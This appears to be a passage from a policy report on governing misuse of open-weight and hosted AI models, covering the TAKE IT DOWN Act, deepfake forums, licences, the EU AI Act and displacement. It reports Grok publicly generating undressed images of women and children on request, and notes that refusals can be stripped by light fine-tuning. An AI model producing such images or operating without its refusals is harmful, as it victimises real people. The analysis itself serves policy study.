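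Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a victim, or somebody acting for them, can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it is non-consensual. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. Each violation can cost the platform up to $53,088, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the law. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) describes a dedicated website where victims can report a platform that misses the deadline.

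The removal duty covers sites and apps that mainly host users' material, and services that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* notes that the duty excludes email and broadband providers. The FTC asked platforms to consider using digital fingerprints to keep removed images from being reposted, and sharing those fingerprints with victim-support organisations.

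This process deals with pictures rather than the models that make them. Getting a picture removed from a social platform does not stop anyone from making another, and victims cannot request the removal of pictures they don't know about. Of 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed in May 2026, only five explicitly covered technology companies. Minnesota passed another that month, banning services that undress people in photos. By July, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had sued to block it. Masnick (2026) strongly condemns such apps but argues that the Minnesota law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

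Enforcement has begun. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. In September, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported that a court had sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison. His crimes involved threats of violence and real as well as AI-made images, so the sentence is a poor guide to what someone would receive for a deepfake alone.

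Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

### Activity on other sites after MrDeepfakes closed

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the act's passage and the closure of MrDeepfakes reduced activity elsewhere. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on the anonymous forum 4chan and on two pornography sites that they call A and B.

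To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, it finds a weighted average of other sexual sections on the same site that closely matches the deepfake section's activity before the events. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the weekly posts in two such sections, the expected number in the deepfake section is

*E* = *w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂, where *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1

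Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on counts of 1,000 and 500 posts give an expected 800 posts. If the deepfake section actually had 950 posts that week, the estimated effect is 150 additional posts.

| Section | Average weekly difference in posts | Result of the statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and AI | +737 | Significant |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | Significant |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | Not significant |
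| Site B, celebrities | −65 | Not significant |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Largest change of ten sections, but too few for a strong test |

Site A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked someone to make a fake sexual image. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

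The results are good evidence that activity on these sites did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the law or the closure pushed people there. Activity on Site A began to depart from its expected level in March, before either event, and 4chan had just returned from an 11-day outage. Image models were also improving, which would increase posts in AI sections more than in the ordinary sections used for comparison.

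The increase was also probably too large to have come only from users moving from MrDeepfakes. An earlier count found 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 a week over the seven years it operated, while Site A alone gained more than 700 a week. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier near the end, however.

The study also ended almost eight months before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours, so it tested the effect of a new criminal offense and the loss of one large site, and cannot show whether the removal process works. A repeat study covering the period since May 2026 would be far more informative, especially if it recorded how long each image stayed online.

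### How quickly xAI changed Grok

Grok is a hosted model, so xAI could change it for everyone without help from a repository or a payment firm. In late December 2025, people began asking Grok, through its account on the social platform X, to undress women and children in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 6,700 images an hour. If that rate had continued all day, each day xAI delayed a change would have added about 160,000 images.

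xAI's first major restriction came on 9 January 2026, when it limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported. The company said this would help it hold abusers accountable, according to PBS, since a paying customer is easier to identify. But the limit applied only to Grok's account on X. Journalists found that people could still make images free of charge through Grok's website and app.

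On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, for any user. It also blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to DW. The next day The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block was not yet fully working. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* recounts that Reuters later found Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

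The announced block came about two to three weeks after the scandal began, and it had gaps. Anthropic had shut down Fable 5 within hours, but shutting down a model is easier than blocking one kind of picture while leaving the rest of the service running. xAI initially answered journalists' questions with "legacy media lies". Because it controlled the service centrally, it could have responded quickly by switching off all image editing while it worked on a better filter, but it chose not to.

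In April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store. Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January and required it to provide information about how it assessed risks and handled complaints. By October, the company, now called SpaceXAI, had also stopped UK users of the separate Grok service from generating or sharing pornography. That month Ofcom (2026) said it had yet to decide whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom finds grounds to think so, it must send X a provisional decision and consider its reply before making a final one.

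### Whether a ban would drive a model out of ordinary commerce

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that the government ban open-weight models that fail a mandatory safety assessment. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models. People would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these companies. The model might survive, but MacCarthy expects ordinary businesses to find it as unattractive as other goods on the criminal market.

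The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, replies that copies of a model spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly asks whether restricting a provider controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily.

MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary businesses. A hospital or bank is unlikely to build a product on an illegal model, because its suppliers, auditors and customers could find out. Technology companies also seem to expect restrictions to affect them. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad limits when the US government was reportedly considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

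The claim that everyone would need Hugging Face or a large cloud company is too strong. Mistral distributed a model over BitTorrent, and Civitai's users had copies of its models elsewhere within days. MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and data centres are the real difficulty and proposes cooperation with China. Such cooperation may be possible, since *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was itself considering export restrictions on open-weight models in July. But more than two countries would have to enforce a ban if hosts elsewhere were willing to serve foreign customers.

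The effect of a hosting ban also depends on the size of the model. Few people can run Kimi K3 without renting data-centre chips, so a ban on hosting it would block most private users as well as businesses, at least where the ban applied. Many image models run on a home computer. Someone who already has a copy of such a model doesn't need a cloud company, so police would have to find the person or the pictures.

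Models for making child sexual abuse images are a useful test of enforcement because the law and the main repositories are unusually strict about them. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic images of minors on Civitai, which reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for abuse images and removing five to ten such models a month. However, Wang and colleagues classified 1,105 models across the eight sites they studied as advertising minors in sexual contexts. They used an AI system to classify the models from their descriptions, and some of the models may depict drawn characters. Strict enforcement can apparently keep the most obvious material off a large site, but such models remain available elsewhere.

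Intermediaries therefore have a better chance of stopping casual users than committed ones. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the app store has no suitable app, the search results lead to a warning and the remaining websites don't accept cards. No study has measured how many people give up. The newly active contributors on Site A are a reason for caution, though some may have moved from another site. A person who belongs to a deepfake forum can ask its members for a new link when an old one stops working. Police usually need evidence from an account, a payment or a victim to stop that person.

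## Licences, laws and who is responsible

Fraud is a crime whichever AI model is used to commit it. It is less clear what the law requires of the company that trained the model, or of someone who modified it to stop refusing harmful requests and uploaded the new version. Developers use licences to try to restrict what later users do with their models. Governments have also begun to impose legal duties on developers, which differ between the European Union, the United States and China.

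### How a licence is meant to bind users

A licence sets out what others may do with a model. It can include an acceptable use policy, as the licence for Meta's Llama models does. Anyone who breaks the terms loses permission to use the model, and the developer can in principle sue them for copyright infringement or breach of contract.

Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 85% stated a licence but only 21% mentioned an acceptable use policy, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). About 61% had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use a model for almost anything.

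Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the sample. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for them, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. Counting it would have raised the share with a policy to about 40%, but someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face has little reason to know the policy exists.

A separate use policy may also conflict with the licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights for any purpose, does not require users to accept anything, and lists all the conditions for redistributing the work. Chae and colleagues argue that these terms are legally incompatible with a list of forbidden uses. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that forbid use in a particular field. A developer who wants to forbid weapons research therefore cannot use the standard licences that most companies' lawyers already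 know.

Custom licences avoid this conflict but may still be hard to enforce in court. Copyright protects human authorship, but an automated process produces a model's weights. There is no settled precedent, though Chae and colleagues think courts are less likely to protect weights than ordinary source code. Without copyright, the developer must rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

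People who tick a box before downloading a model have probably agreed to its terms, but those who get the same files from a file-sharing network, or download one of the many derivatives with a looser licence than the original model, probably have not.

To enforce even valid terms, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and sue. None of these steps would threaten the parcel-fraud gang, which runs its model at home. But a bank's lawyers will probably read the licence before the bank uses the model. Licences therefore mostly restrain organisations that were unlikely to commit serious misuse anyway, though they may stop a reputable company from building something like a sexual chatbot on Google's Gemma.

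There is little evidence of enforcement against people who use open weights. The court rulings that Chae and colleagues rely on concern ordinary software and websites. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Llama for Chinese military purposes, which its licence explicitly prohibited, as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. An American court order would probably have little effect on a military laboratory in China.

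### Combining model cards, policies and licences

Chae and colleagues propose three layers of documents. A model card would give information, an acceptable use policy would set limits, and a licence written for AI models would give those limits legal force.

They consider current model cards inadequate. About three quarters of those they examined had fields on safety, but many gave only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without saying what the developer had tested. Popular models were no better documented. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related terms in the documentation.

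Their replacement, a safety card, would list the models and synthetic data that influenced a model, the source of its safety training, and its behaviour in realistic tests of misuse. A company that adapted a distilled model could then check whether the model's refusals came from another developer's system. The new licence would be a revised Apache 2.0 with the use policy attached. It would cover rights other than copyright and state whether users may train other models on the model's output.

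This would remove the contradiction between licence and policy and make the rules clearer to users, but it would not help a developer find a breach on somebody's home computer. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest other means of enforcement, including warnings before download, user reports, and removal of repeatedly misused models from repositories. Most of these depend on the repository rather than the courts.

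Adoption would also be voluntary. A developer competing for users may prefer the ordinary Apache licence because it places fewer conditions on them. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that Z.AI released GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model at the time, under the MIT licence. A rival with stricter terms would have had to convince customers that the extra legal work was worthwhile. Chae and colleagues also leave open how to measure whether better documents reduce misuse.

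### What the EU asks of model developers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of their licence terms. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models already on the EU market when the rules took effect, such as Llama 3.3, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

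Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider is normally the company that develops a model and first offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. If that company uploads the model to Hugging Face, the company, not Hugging Face, is the provider.

Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

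According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models need not prepare either kind of technical documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption from appointing a representative makes enforcement harder, because the authorities may have nobody in Europe to contact about a foreign open-weight model.

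A model counts as open source under EU law only if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to get separate permission. However, the European Commission allows a qualifying licence to forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate. A qualifying licence can therefore contain restrictions that the Open Source Initiative would reject.

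The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate one trained with fewer. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest these duties by arguing that the model is less capable than the leading ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards make it safe.

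These duties last as long as the model is in use, which is difficult for a developer that cannot fix other people's copies or count the incidents those copies cause.

### The one-third rule

Somebody who modifies a model can also become a provider. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. A common estimate of the operations used in training is

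*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the weights.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and somebody else fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens:

Original training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

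One third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The fine-tuning uses 1/5,000 of the threshold amount of computing. The modifier would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider under this test.

The threshold covers modifications that use a lot of compute, but people can make a model much more dangerous with far less. Removing refusals can take a few hundred examples. The heaviest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, or about 0.06% of the number used in the original training. Merging two models or quantising one may involve no training at all.

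The European Commission chose a proportion so that people who modify small models would not face a stricter rule than those who modify large ones. It also argues that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification would change the model's systemic risk. But a developer can easily foresee that somebody will remove its model's refusals, so it could test the model without them before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

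If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For the 70-billion-weight model, this would lower the threshold about 63-fold, to 3.3 × 10²² operations, and fine-tuning on 79 billion tokens would exceed it. People who adapt a model can therefore face more regulation if its developer keeps details of its training secret.

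The guidelines aim to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could plausibly do this with very little compute. But the FAQ says that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and the guidelines acknowledge that few currently do. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

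### What the EU rules leave uncovered

Most people who modify models therefore have no duties as model providers. Even those above the threshold generally have to document only their changes and the new data. They take on the full duties for systemic risk only if the original model was classed as posing systemic risk.

The Act may also not cover an anonymous hobbyist, because it applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". That includes free products but may not include something a person shares for fun. A person who modifies a model and keeps it at home has not supplied it to anyone. If the Act does apply, an official still has to find out who runs the account.

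A foreign developer can also shift responsibility by clearly excluding the EU from the places where people may distribute or use its model. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. It may know little about how the developer trained the model, which makes the model harder to document and test.

More efficient training also makes the EU's threshold less effective. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model trained with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations would match one trained a year earlier with 10²⁵ but fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or designate the model individually, but somebody has to notice the model before the Commission can designate it.

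Some other EU rules apply regardless of how much computing a model's maker used. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban could apply to a nudify app built on a small modified model whose maker is far below the one-third threshold. Authorities would still have to identify the operator, which is easier for an app that takes payments than for a model on a home computer.

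### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

Some requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Open-weight developers must also publish these summaries, so they can receive the same kind of request, but the question about monitoring is much harder for them to answer.

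If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, order changes and impose fines. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. After four months, the reported action consists mainly of questions. Investigations normally begin this way, but there is not yet evidence that the Commission can change an unwilling foreign developer's behaviour.

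Companies can show that they meet their legal duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Soares reports that Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, signed the code, as did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Meta did not. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

### American states and Congress

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety risks. Chae and colleagues give its threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The 70-billion-weight model would fall below California's threshold by a factor of about 16. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on large developers of frontier models.

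California's law generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York's gives them 72 hours. A large company can follow the stricter rule everywhere. A foreign company that only posts model weights online might ignore both laws, and a state would probably struggle to collect a fine from it. Neither law is aimed at an ordinary person who fine-tunes a model.

Congress has not settled on a national approach. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. Her new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and override only less strict state laws. States could therefore keep tougher rules, and developers would still face different rules in different states. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

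Other federal proposals concern where a model comes from. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that American businesses already use these models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

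Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a report that proposes banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The US Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Such bans are fairly easy to enforce because the government controls its own purchases and can question its contractors. They do not stop a private company or an individual from downloading the same model.

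The Trump administration has also considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, The Straits Times reported in November (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The rule would apply to Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service. The duty would fall on companies the government can find. Disclosure might reveal which businesses rely on Chinese models, but criminals would not declare theirs, and a company might not know which model its supplier uses.

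A law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a further obstacle, since weights may count as speech under the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

### Export rules and published weights

Export controls normally require a company to get permission before sending something sensitive abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule could also apply to foreign models trained on certain American chips.

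The rule excluded published weights, so a developer could avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights. It also excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. Each larger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The second exclusion had some logic, since guarding a model's weights does little good if anyone can download an equally powerful model, but the rule gave no protection against the open release itself.

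The department later said it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The new rule instead requires permission to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This may make it harder for a Chinese developer to train its next model, but it has no effect on weights that people already have.

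Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Access to a hosted model is one, as the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The order behind the shutdown treated access to a model as an export, a legal theory that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes as novel. The theory would be even harder to apply to weights on a public website, where nobody approves individual users.

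Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. It also says the controls would do little about misuse within the United States. An export rule does not apply to an American who downloads an American model to defraud other Americans.

### Talk of sanctions on Chinese developers

In July 2026 the White House threatened Moonshot with sanctions over its alleged distillation of an Anthropic model and improper use of Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation.

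One possible response to distillation by Chinese open-weight developers was to put them on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the government will probably refuse it. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in June that officials had approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but that the administration had held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October.

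Adding a developer to the Commerce Department's Entity List would hurt it by cutting off its American suppliers, but would not by itself prohibit people from using weights the developer had already published. The department listed Z.AI in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Financial sanctions that forbade dealings with a developer might deter more American businesses than a listing would. Semafor's technology editor argued that governments cannot stop software at the border and should strengthen their own defences instead.

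These measures also target models based on their origin and training, regardless of their safeguards. A Chinese model with excellent safeguards could face sanctions over distillation, while an American model without any would be unaffected.

### China's own rules

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, they mostly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and focus less on issues particular to advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected abilities.

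The measures mainly bind companies that offer AI services to the public in China. A Chinese host of Kimi K3 would have to control what the service produces. Somebody running the same weights privately in Brazil would not, nor would a Brazilian company serving only local customers. Chinese authorities have far more influence over a Chinese developer before it publishes a model. In July, Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on open-weight models, which would use that influence.

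### Whether the law is fragmented

The rules place duties on different people, and few apply to somebody who modifies a model anonymously.

| Rule | Who bears the duty | Foreign developers | Anonymous modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or acceptable use policy | People who accepted the terms | Can set terms for their own models | Bound if they accepted, but hard to find |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The model's provider | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | Usually covered only above the one-third threshold |
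| EU ban on systems that make sexual abuse imagery | Those who offer or use a banned system | Covered if the system is on the EU market | Possibly covered, but hard to find |
| California's and New York's frontier laws | Developers of the most advanced models | Probably covered if they do business in the state | Not covered in ordinary cases |
| US export rule of January 2025, now rescinded | Exporters of advanced closed weights | Could be covered if they used American chips, unless they published the weights | Published weights excluded |
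| US Entity List | Companies that supply a listed firm | Lose access to American suppliers | Unaffected unless listed |
| US disclosure plan, not adopted | American companies that use Chinese models | May lose customers | Unaffected |
| China's 2023 measures | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China | Covered if they offer such a service | Private use not covered |

Developers therefore face different legal duties for the same model in different jurisdictions. If a Chinese company published the 70-billion-weight model under an open-source licence, the EU would require a copyright policy and a training summary. The model would fall below California's threshold, and no US federal law would require a safety test. In China, the company's duties would depend largely on whether it also offered the model as a service.

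The EU also divides supervision between the AI Office, which covers general-purpose models, and national authorities, which cover most other AI systems. Both might be involved if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice because the original model was flawed and a hospital supplier made the flaw worse.

When a person modifies a model and shares it under an invented name, the main problem is common to all of these systems: the person is hard to find. Harmonising the thresholds would help developers, but it would not solve this problem. A common rule on what developers must test before release would help more, because it would apply while somebody still controlled the weights.

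### Targeting harmful acts instead of models

Some critics think governments should mostly avoid regulating models and instead punish people who use them to cause harm. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that hostility to open weights leads policymakers to the wrong ways of dealing with misuse. It recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

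Laws against fraud, hacking and harassment apply even to someone who runs a private copy of a model, whatever the model's size or origin, and they don't need a new threshold each time training gets cheaper. The criminal part of the Take It Down Act works this way. Such laws also impose no paperwork on the researchers and small businesses that adapt models for legitimate purposes.

Enforcing laws against harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, requires a victim or investigator to notice the harm and police to find a suspect. That is difficult when the suspect used a private model under a false name from another country. The threat of punishment also does little to deter people who don't expect to be caught or don't care. The fraudster may have no money to compensate the victims, and under a law aimed only at fraud, the developer owes them nothing, even if it released the model without testing it.

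MacCarthy therefore rejects an exemption from safety duties for open models. He argues that the ordinary use of any AI model creates foreseeable risks, so its developer should have to reduce them whether or not it publishes the weights. Such a duty would cost small developers more than a law against harmful acts would, and they could not guarantee that their safeguards would stay in place once the weights were public. Limiting the duty to the most capable models would avoid much of that cost.

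How far to rely on each approach depends largely on the harm. For parcel fraud, police and banks can act against the crime itself, and a safety test before release would achieve little because even weak models can write the scam messages. Prosecution is a poor answer to an engineered virus because it could begin only after people had died. The developer's decision whether to publish a model may be the last chance to prevent it from helping someone make such a virus.

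## Whether restricting access preserves oversight or moves use out of sight

A provider can monitor how people use its hosted model only while they keep using it. If the provider tightens its rules, some of the people it most wants to watch may switch to a model that nobody monitors. This is the displacement argument against strict limits on access. Governments that restrict open-weight models face a similar problem, because users may turn to foreign hosts or share copies privately.

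### When stricter rules catch fewer people

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a hosted model and the provider catches 60% of them, or 600. It then adds identity checks and tighter filters, which raise the share it catches to 80%, but 400 of the people move to open-weight models on their own computers. The provider now catches 480 of the remaining 600, and the total number who escape detection rises from 400 to 520. The provider sees only that it is catching a fifth fewer people, which it could mistake for success.

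If *L* people leave, the provider catches 0.8 × (1,000 − *L*). That is more than the original 600 only if fewer than 250 leave.

Supporters of strict rules can reply that the people who leave may get a weaker model. Let *h* be the harm an average misuser does with the alternative, as a share of the harm the same person would do with the hosted model. If everyone the provider catches stops, the total harm is:

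Before the new rules: 400

After the new rules: 120 + 400*h*

The stricter rules therefore reduce harm if *h* is below 0.7, even though the provider catches fewer people. If more than 120 of the 400 give up instead of switching, harm falls even when the alternative is just as good.

But a ban may not stop anyone. If all the banned users also switch to the alternative, the totals become 400 + 600*h* before the stricter rules and 120 + 880*h* after. The stricter rules then help if the alternative is even slightly weaker, since the banned users would have ended up there anyway.

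*h* depends on the crime. It is close to 1 for parcel fraud and probably much lower for a difficult cyberattack. It also rises as open-weight models improve, so a rule that reduces harm this year may not do so next year. An average can also mislead if one of the 400 is a virologist and the rest are spammers.

The calculation leaves out what a provider gains from catching misuse. The provider can report the people responsible to the police and use their methods to improve its filters, but it loses both opportunities when they leave.

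### Evidence that people move

The covert platform for life scientists is a direct example of displacement, because its operator moved some questions to more permissive models after Anthropic's bans. The platform still used Claude for other work, so its customers evidently valued the stronger model enough to risk another ban. Roleplay on OpenRouter also shifted towards open-weight models, possibly because of their looser filters, though most roleplay is harmless.

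*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) applies the argument to limits on open weights. Gomes expects such limits to push people towards informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western rules unless there is a supervised alternative. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

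Both examples show that people evade bans, but they provide little evidence about misusers who leave a monitored model. When an employee secretly uses a public chatbot, the employer loses oversight, but the chatbot's provider can still see the requests. Smuggled chips let a developer train or run models, which is a different problem from a fraudster switching services.

Gomes thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more people's use open to audit. The paper's preferred solution is to leave weights widely available and build oversight into the hardware, with chips that can prove what they have run. This could help with large models in data centres but would do little about the computers people already own, and Gomes accepts that older hardware is an unsolved problem.

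### Marginal risk in six steps

The displacement argument depends on comparing a restricted model with what people would use instead. Marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible, depends on the same comparison. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk.

An assessor first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The next two steps are to establish how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences work against it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm. The fifth step is to judge how easily society could defend itself against the added harm, and the last is to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

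Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People target acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for finding flaws | Photo editors and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 images |
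| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same search tools | Platforms remove known images, but the software is already widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many real cases; open models can learn a particular person's likeness, and non-experts can use the result |
| Ease of new defences | Fairly good, since defenders can use AI on their own systems | Poor for general image models; better for models of one person and for the images themselves |
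| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing the models already released |

They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding flaws and considerable for sexual images, so a single verdict on "open models" would be wrong for at least one of these harms. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it does not establish that open models increase it.

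Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not determine whether to publish a model. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How the answer changes with the baseline

The low rating for software flaws is now out of date. In 2024 no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. By 2026 Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a small corporate network, and GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities. The assumption about defenders is also weaker now, because the best tools went first to a small group of companies.

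The result also depends on what the assessor compares a model with. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge. A person with a search engine scores 20, the best existing open-weight model scores 50 and the best hosted model scores 58. The release adds 40, 10 or 2 points, depending on the baseline. If safeguards limit a misuser of the hosted model to the equivalent of 30 points, the release adds 30 points over that model rather than 2.

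How risky gpt-oss-120b appears in OpenAI's tests also depends on the baseline. Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. Compared with those models, gpt-oss added little. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the level these models had reached was itself a reason for concern.

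*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers do not agree on a baseline. Shifting baselines can hide the build-up of small risks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a "boiling frog" scenario.

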